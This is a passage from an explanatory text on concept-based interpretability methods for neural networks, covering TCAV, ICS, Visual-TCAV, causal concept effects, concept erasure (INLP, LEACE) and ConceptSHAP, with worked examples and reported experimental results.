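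The maximum-entropy baseline makes the model's prediction uncertain by design, but attributions from it may still be misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a tiny, carefully chosen change to an image can bring a class score to zero, and that attributions from such a baseline can reflect the change instead of the image. A search for the nearest activation with an uncertain prediction could find this kind of baseline. Most of the difference between a and a₀ would then lie in whatever direction most easily makes the prediction uncertain, which may have little to do with dogs.

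### Zebras and basketball

On ordinary photographs, Schrouff and colleagues mostly used a white baseline and found consistent results with a black one. At the last layer of EfficientNet-B3, an image classifier, "striped" and "horse" both scored high for zebras. In three hand-picked pictures, "striped" scored higher when the zebra was close to the camera and "horse" scored higher when it was far away.

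"Dotted" and "zigzagged" had TCAV scores of 0.176 and 0.0002 for zebras, which suggest a strong negative effect, but their ICS scores overlapped with those of CAVs trained on shuffled labels. These results are compatible because adding dots might well lower the zebra logit, but a zebra has no dots, so dots contribute nothing to the prediction.

For the class "basketball", TCAV gave a score of 1 to the ball, the hoop, the floor and the jersey, so it couldn't rank them. It also gave 0.85 to perceived gender and 0.91 to perceived race. ICS ranked the ball first, then the hoop, the floor and the jersey, and its scores for gender and race were indistinguishable from those for the shuffled CAVs.

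Schrouff and colleagues say this doesn't prove that the model is unbiased. The race CAV was only 75% accurate, and ICS shrinks when a CAV is poor. The gender CAV is less suspect because it was 94% accurate. The scores also measure how much gender and race contributed in 100 basketball pictures compared with a blank white image. They don't show what would happen if the same player looked like a different gender or race.

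### Too few examples in a wide layer

When Schrouff and colleagues first applied ICS to larger networks with few concept pictures, some scores fell below 0.1%. The effect was worst in the early layers, which have the most neurons. With few examples, many directions separate the concept pictures from the others equally well, so the CAV may point far from the direction the network uses.

In a layer with d neurons, the cosine between two unrelated directions is typically about 1/√d. ICS with a blank baseline multiplies two projections onto the CAV, so a nearly random CAV shrinks the score by a factor of about d. The TCAV score doesn't shrink, because it counts signs, and it can be 0 or 1 for the same CAV. A score near zero is safer than a wrong score of 0 or 1, but it can also make readers miss a concept that matters.

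On BARS, reducing the number of examples per neuron from 30 to 0.1 lowered the ICS contrast from about 0.45 to 0.15. On BAM, adding flipped and recoloured copies of the concept pictures improved results in most layers with the concept-forgetting baseline, but helped only marginally with a black baseline. This fits the formula, because the concept-forgetting path runs exactly along the CAV, so an error in the CAV affects only the slope and not the distance travelled.

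### Do the scores help people?

Schrouff and colleagues asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to guess, for each of 40 pictures, whether an image classifier's top prediction would be "zebra". One group saw no concept scores. A second saw how ICS was distributed across zebra pictures in general, and a third saw both that distribution and the ICS scores for each picture.

| Explanation | Participants | Accuracy | Agreement between participants |
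|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Global | 28 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Global and local | 23 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The global scores didn't help and may have done slight harm. Schrouff and colleagues suggest that the task was a poor test of these scores because it concerned single images, many of them unusual cases.

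The local scores clearly helped, perhaps because participants could treat the size of the scores as a clue to the model's prediction. ICS depends on the model's output for the picture, as the last-layer formula shows. For one picture, of a cross between a donkey and a zebra, every score was zero and the model didn't predict "zebra". A participant could get this right without knowing anything about how the model uses stripes. The study also had no group that saw TCAV's sensitivities or pixel maps for each picture, so it can't show that integrating the gradient caused the improvement. On the 11 pictures that the model got wrong, participants' accuracy rose only from 0.68 to 0.74, which was not statistically significant.

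### Adding a location

ICS doesn't show where in the picture the network found the stripes. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) shows this by applying IG to feature maps, the grids of values that an image network's channels produce.

They compute a CAV by subtracting average activations, then average it over all positions to get one weight per channel. They multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results to get a concept map, which is high wherever the network detects the concept. They then rescale the map to run from 0 to 1, using typical values from the concept pictures and the random pictures as the endpoints.

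Next they compute an IG score for every channel at every position, with feature maps of all zeros as the baseline. They keep only the positive scores and rescale them. For the class whose logit rises most from the baseline, the rescaled scores add up to 1, and for other classes they add up to proportionally less. The concept's attribution is then

attribution = Σ over positions [ concept map × Σ over channels (channel weight × IG score) ]

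with negative channel weights set to 0 and the largest set to 1.

Suppose two channels have weights 1 and 0.25. Their IG scores are 0.4 and 0.2 on a zebra's flank, and 0.3 and 0.1 in the background. If the concept map is 1 on the flank and 0 in the background, the score for "striped" is 1 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.45. The background adds nothing to this score, even though it raised the class score.

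In one example, a network mistook an ox for a dalmatian, and "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit on this scale. But the method discards negative scores, so it can't show a concept counting against a class. De Santis and colleagues also warn against adding the attributions of different concepts, because concepts such as "car" and "wheel" overlap.

### Testing Visual-TCAV

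De Santis and colleagues trained networks on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, adding a letter in a coloured square to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the pictures. They then tested each network on pictures with the wrong letter. Accuracy would stay high if the network relied on the object and fall if it relied on the letter.

Visual-TCAV's attributions for cucumbers and their misleading "T" closely followed the change in accuracy. TCAV gave high scores to both objects and letters in most networks trained with letters, even when accuracy showed that one mattered much more. Visual-TCAV attributed almost nothing to the "Z" on zebra pictures. This was correct, because the network trained with letters on every picture classified anything without a "C" or a "T" as a zebra. The result also shows a limit of the method, because a score for a concept that is present cannot represent the missing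 letters that the network relied on.

In another test, GPT-5 looked at explanations of 60 pictures for two of the networks and judged whether the object or the letter mattered more. It was right 98% of the time with Visual-TCAV, 72% with Grad-CAM and 66% with pixel-level IG. The test gave Visual-TCAV an advantage, because its explanations included a number for each of the two concepts, while the other methods supplied only a heatmap.

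De Santis and colleagues also gradually subtracted concepts from the last layer of four larger networks and tracked the class logit. Concepts with higher attributions generally caused larger drops, and in three of the networks, ranking concepts by attribution and by logit drop gave the same order. But each class had only two or three concepts to rank, and the subtraction used the same channel weights as the attribution, so the rankings could agree even if those weights described the wrong concept.

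Visual-TCAV appears less sensitive to the baseline than ICS. Replacing the all-zero feature maps with average ones or random noise changed the attributions by 0.009 to 0.027 on average, depending on the network. Part of this stability may come from the rescaling, which sets the total for the top class to 1 whatever the baseline. The test also covered only five concepts, each closely tied to its class, such as "honeycombed" for honeycombs. The order of the images by attribution barely changed, with rank correlations of about 0.97 or higher. But each correlation compares images for a single concept, so it doesn't show whether two concepts would keep their order under a different baseline.

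## Can a concept's importance be measured by leaving it out?

Leave-one-out needs a version of the input with one feature missing. An analyst can remove a pixel by turning it grey, but there is no equally simple way to remove "striped" from a photograph, so the analyst first has to decide what "the same zebra without stripes" means. The analyst can edit the picture, edit the activation inside the network, or give each picture another picture's amount of stripes. For example, ICS with a concept-forgetting baseline edits the activation by subtracting a multiple of the CAV.

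### Editing the picture

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define a concept's importance in the way a medical trial defines the effect of a drug:

CaCE = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

E is an average over images, f is the classifier's output, and C is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The do-operator sets C to 1 or 0 and leaves the other concepts alone. Without it, the formula would compare images that happen to contain the concept with images that don't.

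The difference matters when concepts occur together. Goyal and colleagues imagine training data in which cars and bicycles have a correlation of 0.8. Pictures with cars then get higher bicycle scores on average, because more of them contain bicycles. But if the classifier ignores cars, editing them out doesn't change the bicycle scores, so the CaCE of "car" is zero.

CaCE is an average of signed effects, so opposite effects can cancel. Suppose the output is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present and 0 otherwise, and each concept is present in a random half of the pictures. Adding or removing either concept always flips the output. But the average output is 1/2 with or without the concept, so both concepts have a CaCE of zero. Averaging the absolute change in each picture's output would avoid this.

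### Two ways to get the edited picture

If researchers create the pictures themselves, they can produce each one with and without the concept and compute CaCE exactly. They can get similar control for language models by editing texts by hand.

For ordinary photographs, Goyal and colleagues use a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks trained on pictures and their labels. The encoder compresses a picture into a short vector, and the decoder generates a picture from that vector together with a class label and a concept label. Changing only the concept label produces approximately the same picture with or without the concept.

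The decoder-only version draws a random vector, generates one picture with the concept and one without it, and compares the classifier's outputs for the two. The encoder-decoder version encodes a real picture, generates a counterpart with the opposite concept label, and compares the classifier's outputs for the counterpart and the original. This version can also score individual pictures. In one example, a classifier gave a face with glasses an 88% probability of being a woman's and gave a generated version without glasses 40%, so the glasses had an effect of 0.48.

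They tested both versions on three two-class tasks and varied how often the concept appeared in each class. The concepts were red for horizontal and vertical bars, a pasted object for bathrooms and showers, and blonde hair for women's and men's faces. The "plain difference" is the same formula without the do-operator:

| Concept, and its share in the two classes | Reference effect | Decoder only | Encoder-decoder | Plain difference | TCAV |
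|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Red, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Object, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Object, 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Blonde, 60% and 40% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Blonde, 99% and 1% | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The plain difference mostly reflects the dataset. In the first row, 60% of red bars and 40% of green bars are horizontal, so even a perfect classifier that ignores colour would show a difference of 0.2. The decoder-only estimate is close to the reference in every row. The encoder-decoder estimate is about half the reference for red and for the object at 99% and 1%, possibly because the encoded vector retains some of the original concept, so changing the label alters the picture too little.

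The reference for blonde hair is weaker than the others because a real photograph can't be retaken with only the hair changed. Goyal and colleagues instead recoloured the hair with StarGAN, another image generator. The TCAV column is also on a different scale from the rest, since a score of 0.5 means no consistent effect. Still, when 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars were red, TCAV gave colour a score of 1, even though the classifier had learned to ignore colour.

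A VAE can learn the same correlations as the classifier and also add a car whenever someone asks for a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues therefore suggest two checks, which they ran on coloured digits. Treating the digit itself as the concept should give a large effect, and it gave 0.152 out of a maximum of 0.2. A random label should have no effect, and it gave 0.003. Failing either check suggests that the estimates are wrong, but they can still be wrong if both checks pass.

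### White cats and black dogs

Yeh and colleagues give an example in which a concept's direction doesn't match its causal effect. A classifier bases its output only on an animal's colour. Cats and dogs are equally common in the data, but nine in ten cats are white and nine in ten dogs are black.

Suppose a layer has one neuron for colour (1 for white, 0 for black) and one for shape (1 for cat, 0 for dog), and the output equals the colour neuron's activation. The average activation is (0.9, 1) for cats and (0.1, 0) for dogs, so a CAV based on the difference of averages points along (0.8, 1). The output's gradient is (1, 0) for every picture. The slope along the "cat" CAV is therefore always positive, and "cat" gets a TCAV score of 1.

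To compute CaCE, we would turn each dog into a cat of the same colour. The output would stay the same, so the causal effect of "cat" is zero.

A classifier-based CAV could avoid the error here, because the shape neuron separates cats from dogs perfectly, so the classifier could ignore colour. In a real layer, shape may be harder to read from the activations than colour, and the classifier would then use both.

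The result is zero because the colour is kept fixed. It doesn't predict what will happen when users send in cats instead of dogs, since those cats will mostly be white and the average output will rise by 0.8.

### Erasing the concept from the activation

Editing the activation requires no image generator. The simplest edit, projecting out a direction, sets the concept coordinate to zero:

a′ = a − (v · a)v

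The concept's importance is then h(a) − h(a′), or the loss of accuracy over a whole dataset.

With an ordinary CAV, this can fail even in a layer with two neurons. In the earlier stripes-and-brightness example, the activation is (c + n, n), where c is the amount of stripes and n is brightness, and the classifier's direction is (1, −1). Projecting it out leaves

a′ = (n + c/2, n + c/2)

The stripes are still there, and the zebra logit in that example changes from c + 3n to 1.5c + 3n. For a picture with c = 1, "removing" the stripes raises the logit by 0.5, although they had contributed 1 to the original logit.

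Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeats the projection to remove concept information that the first one left behind. It trains a new classifier on the projected activations, removes that direction too, and continues until a linear classifier does hardly better than always guessing the most common label. In the example, the next direction is (1, 1). Removing it erases the stripes completely, but also erases the brightness.

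Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to measure which grammatical properties BERT, a language model, uses to predict words. They erased a property from BERT's last layer and recorded how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94%:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
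|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probe accuracy measures how well a linear classifier can read a property before erasure. It had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure (about 0.09), though six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well. In the clearest case, the layer encodes phrase boundaries, but removing them did not harm word prediction.

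Elazar and colleagues conclude that the other four properties matter. The evidence is good for part of speech, because erasing it did far more damage than removing random directions. The evidence is weak for grammatical relations, because INLP removed 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions and random removal was almost as harmful. When BERT had to predict hidden words instead, erasing grammatical relations and removing random directions both left it with 4.7% accuracy.

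### Removing as little as possible

*LEACE* (2023) presents an eraser, least-squares concept erasure, that needs only one step. It rests on a theorem about linear classifiers. No linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess if, and only if, the average activation is the same with and without the concept. (The theorem covers the usual convex training losses.) An eraser therefore only has to make the averages equal, and LEACE does so with the smallest possible mean squared change. For a yes-or-no concept, its formula simplifies to

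a′ = a − δ × [w · (a − μ)] / (w · δ)

Here δ is the difference between the two average activations, μ is the overall average, and w is δ multiplied by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix. w is a filter and δ is a pattern, as the section on overlapping concepts uses those terms. LEACE uses w to measure how much of the concept is present, then subtracts that amount along δ.

In the two-neuron example, w points along (1, −1) and δ along (1, 0). If half the pictures have c = 1 and the rest have c = 0, the activations become (1/2 + n, n). Every picture now has the average amount of stripes and its original brightness. The logit is 1/2 + 3n, which removes the difference of 1 between striped and plain pictures.

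Simple projection is enough if the activations have a mean of zero, equal variances and no correlations. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that it is equivalent to LEACE under these conditions.

The choice of erasure method can change the conclusion. The LEACE researchers repeated the part-of-speech experiment on each of BERT's layers. INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the information, while LEACE removed 17. Erasure seemed to matter most at layer 6 with INLP, but with LEACE it had little effect before layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) cites findings that further INLP steps can act much like random projections once linear classifiers can no longer detect the concept.

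### What survives erasure

A nonlinear function can use a concept even when examples with and without it have the same average activation. In the layer described earlier, the concept examples form a ring around the others, and the logit depends only on the distance from the centre. Both groups have the same average, so LEACE would remove nothing and the concept's measured importance would be zero, although nothing else affects the output.

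This also happens in trained networks. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in experiments with bird photographs, projection and LEACE can both leave information about a concept in the covariance of the activations, where a quadratic probe recovers it.

A concept can also survive erasure within groups. Suppose women have higher values than men along some direction among nurses, and lower values by the same amount among surgeons. If all four groups are the same size, women and men have the same overall average, so LEACE leaves this direction alone. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes equal overall averages from the stricter condition of equal averages within each class of the task. It also notes that for a yes-or-no concept, LEACE removes at most one direction, after rescaling the activations to have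 equal variance and no correlation.

Nonlinear erasers remove more than linear ones. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested erasing gender from short biographies, where always guessing the more common gender is right 53.7% of the time. After erasure, three kinds of nonlinear probe predicted gender with only 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy, while accuracy for the person's profession stayed between 73% and 75%. On another dataset, the best of these probes was still about seven percentage points above guessing. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports a trade-off in which the concept became harder to recover as its eraser kept fewer dimensions. The LEACE paper conjectures that no eraser can stop every possible nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

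A concept's importance depends on how the rest of the network, whose weights are fixed, uses it. A new probe can find information that the network never uses, and it can also miss changes that affect the network. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) examines a soft filter that shrinks some coordinates without deleting them. Across three language models, new linear probes had a balanced accuracy of 0.893 both before and after filtering, because a new probe can compensate with larger weights. The original network can't do that, so its output may change even though no information has disappeared.

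### Shuffling the concept

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, avoid choosing a value for "absent". They first change the network so that each chosen concept has its own axis in one layer. Whitening gives the layer's coordinates zero mean, equal variances and no correlations, and a rotation then aligns one axis with each concept's example pictures. A module that does both replaces a standard normalisation step, and the network trains for one more pass over the data. On a scene-recognition dataset, four networks modified this way stayed within one percentage point of their original accuracy.

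To score a concept, they shuffle its coordinate among the test pictures and divide the new loss by the old one:

concept importance = loss after shuffling / original loss

A ratio of 1 means that the network did equally well with the wrong values. "Airplane" had a high ratio for the class "airfield" and a ratio near 1 for "bedroom". In a network that detects malignant skin lesions, a patient age under 20 had a ratio of about 1, while a lesion size of at least 10 mm had a higher ratio than roughly three quarters of the layer's 512 axes. The most important axis had no label. Based on the pictures with the highest values on it, this axis seemed to respond to the borders of lesions, which doctors also use in diagnosis.

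Shuffling works only if the pictures differ in the concept. If every test picture is a zebra, each one gets another zebra's stripes and the ratio stays near 1. Chen and colleagues therefore score a concept for a single class using a loss that compares that class with all the others.

The ratio also depends on the network's original loss. An increase of 0.1 gives a ratio of 1.2 if the loss was 0.5, but 3 if it was 0.05. And the scores describe the altered network, which may use the concepts differently from the original.

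### When either concept is enough

All of these methods fail for the zebra detector that fires for either stripes or a horse-like shape when a picture has both. Repainting the zebra, erasing its stripes from the activation, or shuffling the stripes among such pictures leaves the output unchanged, as does removing only the shape, because the remaining feature is enough to make the detector fire.

One remedy is to include pictures in which the other cause is missing. If the detector outputs 1 when a picture has stripes or a horse-like shape, and 0 otherwise, the CaCE of "striped" is 1 − p, where p is the share of pictures with the shape. The score is 0 when every picture has the shape and 0.8 when only a fifth do, so it depends on the mix of pictures as well as on the network.

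Removing concepts together can show importance that removing them one at a time misses. For example, if erasing either stripes or shape leaves the output at 1, but erasing both lowers it to 0, then either concept alone is enough to keep the output at 1. Shapley values extend this idea by averaging a concept's effect over all combinations of the other concepts.

Removing a broader concept may also help when several features carry the same information. Suppose a system that screens job applications infers gender from either the first name or the pronouns. Removing only one has no effect because the other remains, but removing "gender" as a single concept covers both. But if the question is whether deleting first names alone would change any decisions, an importance of zero is correct.

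A concept can also be redundant across layers, because later layers may rebuild it from whatever information remains after erasure. The LEACE paper therefore also erases part of speech from every layer in turn, fitting each eraser to activations that the earlier erasers have already changed, a procedure it calls concept scrubbing.

### Removals unlike anything in the data

Editing a concept out of an input can change a network's output because the edited input is strange, rather than because the concept is missing. Yeh and colleagues raise this objection to methods that mask concepts in a picture. Goyal and colleagues' controlled datasets largely avoid this problem because both classes include training pictures with and without the concept, although some combinations make up only 1% of a class. For real photographs, the result depends on the image generator. The decoder-only method compares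 two generated pictures, so flaws common to both may partly cancel. The encoder-decoder method compares a real picture with a generated one, so any flaw in the generated picture can be mistaken for an effect of the concept.

Edited activations can be just as strange, as the results of concept scrubbing suggest. The table gives the prediction error of three language models in bits per byte, where lower is better:

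| Model | No erasure | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

SAL is an older erasure method that ignores correlations between neurons. It removes the same concept as LEACE but does much more damage, so much of that damage can't come from losing part-of-speech information. The LEACE paper concludes that using SAL alone would have overestimated the concept's importance.

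The same may be true of LEACE. After it erased part-of-speech information, Pythia 12B did worse than a model that ignores context and uses only the frequency of each token. Losing that information alone shouldn't make predictions worse than ignoring context entirely, so unfamiliar activations probably also disrupted the network. Random erasure is the usual control for this, but it matches only the number of directions removed. If the concept's directions carry more of the activations' variance than random ones do, removing them also changes the activations more.

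Shuffling keeps each coordinate within its normal range, but it can produce combinations that never occur, such as an airfield's activation with a bedroom's value for "airplane". Whitening reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because uncorrelated coordinates can still depend on each other.

One could instead retrain the model on the edited data so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. But retraining measures how useful the concept is to a new model, which can be quite different from its importance to the original model. In the LEACE paper, erasing gender from BERT's representations of biographies reduced the gap between women and men in a profession classifier's success rate from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the erased representations raised the gap to 0.158.

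### Removing more than the concept

Ideally, removing one concept would leave every other concept unchanged. CaCE relies on this being possible, but Goyal and colleagues note that it can fail when concepts exclude each other. For example, setting "bald" to present while keeping "blonde hair" present describes no real face.

LEACE has a different problem, because it removes every linear trace of the concept, including traces in correlated concepts. In the cat example, it uses the shape neuron's value to subtract a multiple of (0.8, 1), so it also changes the colour neuron. The output falls by 0.4 for every cat and rises by 0.4 for every dog, which removes the average difference of 0.8 between them. Like TCAV, erasure therefore wrongly makes "cat" look important to a classifier that uses only colour.

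Balanced examples solve this if the analyst knows which concept to balance. If half the cats and half the dogs are white and the rest are black, the difference of averages is (0, 1), and erasing "cat" doesn't affect colour. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes another option, SPLINCE, which erases a concept while preserving the covariance between the activations and the task's label.

Elazar and colleagues check for side effects of erasure by attaching the erased property's correct value to each activation and retraining the final layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property can account for the damage. For coarse part of speech, word accuracy rose from 62% to 97%, but for grammatical relations it reached only 74%, so the erasure must have removed something else as well. This check somewhat overstates the recovery, because attaching the property and retraining added three to four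 points even without erasure.

Concept whitening separates concepts by design, which may be too strict for concepts that naturally occur together. Chen and colleagues give the example of "airplane" and "sky" and suggest allowing correlations within a group of related axes while keeping different groups uncorrelated. An analyst could then shuffle a whole group at once, which would keep the combinations within it realistic but produce only one score for the group.

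## Can Shapley values be computed over concepts?

Computing Shapley values requires a payoff for every set of concepts, including sets that lack most of them, and it is hard to remove even one concept cleanly. In *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) avoid removing concepts by giving a small network only the scores of the concepts in the set and measuring how much of the classifier's accuracy the network can recover. Their method, ConceptSHAP, divides the recovered accuracy among the concepts.

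### Rebuilding an activation from a few numbers

ConceptSHAP starts from m concept vectors, each of length 1. An algorithm can find these vectors, or they can be CAVs for concepts a person chose, as in *LIBERTy* (2026), which applies ConceptSHAP to language models.

Image networks usually have a separate activation vector for each position in the picture. One late layer of VGG16 has 49 positions with 512 numbers each. The concept score at a position is the dot product of its activation vector and the concept vector. The method sets scores below a threshold to zero, because a low dot product means that the position doesn't resemble the concept. It then scales the vector of scores at each position to length 1. With ten concepts, this reduces the layer's 25,088 activations to 490 scores.

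A learned map g turns these scores back into a full activation, and the upper half of the original network, h, classifies the result. In the experiments, g is a network with two layers and 500 hidden units. Training changes only g, to make h(g(scores)) give the correct label as often as possible. The completeness score of a set S is

η(S) = (best accuracy from the scores in S − chance accuracy) / (network's accuracy − chance accuracy)

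Suppose a network identifies 90% of pictures correctly, chance accuracy is 2%, and the best g reaches 80%. Completeness is then 0.78/0.88, or about 0.89.

Yeh and colleagues kept h instead of training an entirely new classifier on the concept scores. They wanted the result to depend on the network under study, and training g alone takes much less computation.

### Dividing up the completeness score

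ConceptSHAP applies the Shapley formula to concepts instead of features, with the completeness score η(S) as the payoff for a set of concepts S. Suppose completeness is 0.6 for stripes alone, 0.5 for hooves alone and 0.9 for both. Stripes add 0.6 if they come first and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 if they come second, so their Shapley value is the average, 0.5. Hooves add 0.5 or 0.3, which averages to 0.4. The two values add up to 0.9, the completeness of both concepts together.

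Leave-one-out gives stripes 0.4 and hooves 0.3, because it counts only what each adds to the other. These scores add up to 0.7. Either concept could supply the missing 0.2 of accuracy, and the Shapley values split it equally between them.

Yeh and colleagues use an exclusive-or to show why single concepts can be uninformative. The output is 1 if an odd number of the m concepts are present and 0 otherwise, and each concept is present in a random half of the inputs, independently of the others. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can still only guess the output, so every incomplete set has a completeness of 0, while the full set has a completeness of 1. When concepts are added in random order, only the last one raises completeness, and each is equally likely to be last, so each has a Shapley value of 1/m. Leave-one-out gives each concept a score of 1, for a total of m.

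In the case m = 2, CaCE gave both concepts a score of zero, and TCAV can also fail to detect them. If the network computes x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, the slope for x₁ is 1 when x₂ is absent and −1 when x₂ is present. Half of the inputs with an output of 1 fall into each case, so the TCAV score is 0.5.

### What the four axioms guarantee

Shapley's uniqueness result holds for concepts as well as features, so ConceptSHAP is the only way to divide η that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, dummy and additivity. Efficiency here means that the concepts' scores add up to the completeness of the full set.

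Because Shapley values are additive, meaning linear in the payoff, a concept's score can be broken down by class. Yeh and colleagues compute completeness separately on the pictures of each class, using the same g, and average the results weighted by class size. Averaging a concept's class scores with the same weights gives its overall score.

Efficiency also requires the empty set to have a completeness of 0. Its completeness can be above 0 if "chance" means choosing a class at random. For example, if there are two classes and 70% of the pictures belong to one of them, g can reach 70% accuracy without any concepts by always predicting that class. The Shapley values then add up to η(all) − η(none), which is less than the completeness of the full set.

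These conditions determine a unique division for any payoff, so they don't show that η is the right payoff to divide. The dummy axiom is the easiest to misread. It gives a score of 0 to a concept that never helps g recover the labels, but a concept that the network ignores can still help g and get a positive score.

### Shapes, animals and film reviews

Yeh and colleagues tested whether their algorithm could find the right concepts in pictures they had made with up to 15 shapes, only five of which determined the labels. The algorithm looked for concept vectors that had high completeness, differed from one another and were close to the activations of similar image patches. Twenty people looked at the patches nearest to each vector and named the shape those patches had in common. With this method, participants identified all five relevant shapes, compared with an average of 3.9 for principal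 component analysis, 3.8 for k-means clustering and 3.0 for ACE, which clusters image segments and selects clusters by TCAV score. This is good evidence that the algorithm finds the relevant concepts, but it doesn't test the importance scores that ConceptSHAP gives them.

They found 70 concepts in a network that classified 50 classes of animals with 90% accuracy, and kept 53 after removing near-duplicates. A concept that looked like grass scored highly for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Another that looked like an oval head with large round eyes scored highly for rabbits, squirrels and weasels.

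The most informative test used film reviews. A network classified reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy, and four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. Yeh and colleagues then added five typical phrases for one concept to the end of every test review and recorded the average prediction, which had been 0.516 (higher is more positive):

| Typical words | ConceptSHAP | Prediction with added phrases | Change |
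|---|---|---|---|
| worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 | −0.413 |
| not, too, never | 0.306 | 0.364 | −0.152 |
| love, good, character | 0.174 | 0.594 | +0.078 |
| excellent, perfect, hilarious | 0.141 | 0.678 | +0.162 |

The concept with the highest ConceptSHAP score, "not, too, never", changed the prediction much less than "worst, awful, waste" did. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the top-scoring concept helps g identify mildly negative reviews that the harsher concept misses. This is plausible, and it shows that a concept's contribution to completeness can be quite different from its effect on the output. Across the four concepts, the rank correlation between the ConceptSHAP score and the size of the change in prediction is zero, but four concepts are far too few to establish a pattern.

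The four scores add up to 0.901, but the efficiency axiom requires 0.97. Part of the difference may come from estimating the scores by regression, and part may come from the empty set having a completeness above 0.

### Sixteen sets, or nine quadrillion

The number of possible sets doubles with each added concept, from 16 for four concepts to about 9 quadrillion for 53. *Verified SHAP* (2026) notes that exact Shapley values for a model's features are #P-hard to compute, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. Evaluating a set of features usually takes one or more runs of the model, but with ConceptSHAP, each new set of concepts in principle requires training a new g.

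Yeh and colleagues use Kernel SHAP, which estimates all the Shapley values together by regression. It computes the payoffs of a sample of sets and fits a linear model in which each set's payoff is the sum of its members' scores. A set with s of the m concepts gets the weight

(m − 1) / [(m choose s) × s × (m − s)]

The regression gives the most weight to very small and very large sets. The scores must also add up to the payoff of the full set. If the regression includes every set, the scores are exactly the Shapley values.

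In the example with stripes and hooves, the regression finds the two numbers closest to 0.6 and 0.5 that add up to 0.9. Since 0.6 and 0.5 add up to 1.1, it lowers each by 0.1, to 0.5 and 0.4. With dozens of concepts, the regression uses only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of concepts, so the estimates depend partly on which sets it samples.

### Asking only the neighbours

Another way to reduce the computation is to assume that most players don't interact. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-wise or Class-wise?*, do this for single pictures. They divide each picture into segments at three resolutions and group similar segments from pictures of the same class into 20 concepts. The players are the segments of one picture, and the payoff of a set is the drop in the class logit when its segments are removed.

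A picture can have more than a hundred segments, so the method computes each segment's Shapley value using only its neighbours, which are the segments next to it and those that belong to the same concept. It samples five neighbours, which takes on the order of 2⁵ = 32 sets. A concept's score for a picture is the sum of its segments' values, and its score for a class is the average of its picture scores.

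They tested the rankings on 20 ImageNet classes by removing the highest-ranked concepts, or by showing the network only those concepts. The table gives the network's accuracy:

| Method | Top concept removed | Top five removed | Only top five shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, which uses TCAV scores | 61.0% | 17.9% | 48.6% |
| Leave-one-out | 34.6% | 8.4% | 61.4% |
| Shapley values, random sampling | 34.5% | 5.9% | 63.4% |
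| Neighbour Shapley | 34.2% | 4.7% | 67.8% |

Neighbour Shapley does best in every column, but leave-one-out does nearly as well, so most of the improvement over ACE comes from removing segments at all. The test removes segments the same way the payoff does, which favours the three removal-based methods over TCAV.

Li and colleagues state that the estimate approaches the Shapley value for the whole neighbourhood as the number of samples grows. This can't be true in general if each sample has only five neighbours. Suppose a zebra has ten striped segments, all of them neighbours, and any one of them is enough to keep the logit high. Each sample can remove at most six segments, the one being scored and five neighbours, so the logit never drops and every sample gives a value of 0. The segment's Shapley value over all ten is a tenth of the total drop. Sampling small groups therefore has the same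 weakness as leave-one-out when features are highly redundant.

### Letting another model do the editing

Generative models can now remove many concepts from an ordinary photograph or sentence. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Attribution*, use this ability in UnCLE, a framework for applying existing feature-level methods to concepts. UnCLE extracts the concepts in one input, such as the objects in a photograph, and chooses random combinations to keep or remove. A generative model produces an input for each combination, and the classifier scores each one. Kernel SHAP or a similar method then analyses the scores as if the concepts were ordinary features.

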